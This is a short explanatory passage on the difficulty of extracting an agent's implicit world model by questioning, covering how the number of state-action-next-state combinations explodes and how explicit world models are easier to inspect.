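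Another obstacle is the number of questions the method requires. It needs a series of questions for each combination of state, action and next state, and even the small test environments had 2,000 combinations (20 × 5 × 20). A world described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and, with 5 actions, about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. An inspector could check just the important ones, but would have to know in advance which they were. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work, and their small tests don't show how many questions a robot or a language model would require.

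An explicit world model is much easier to query, because an inspector can enter a state and an action and get a prediction immediately. The inspector still has to work out what the prediction means and whether the agent uses that model when it acts.
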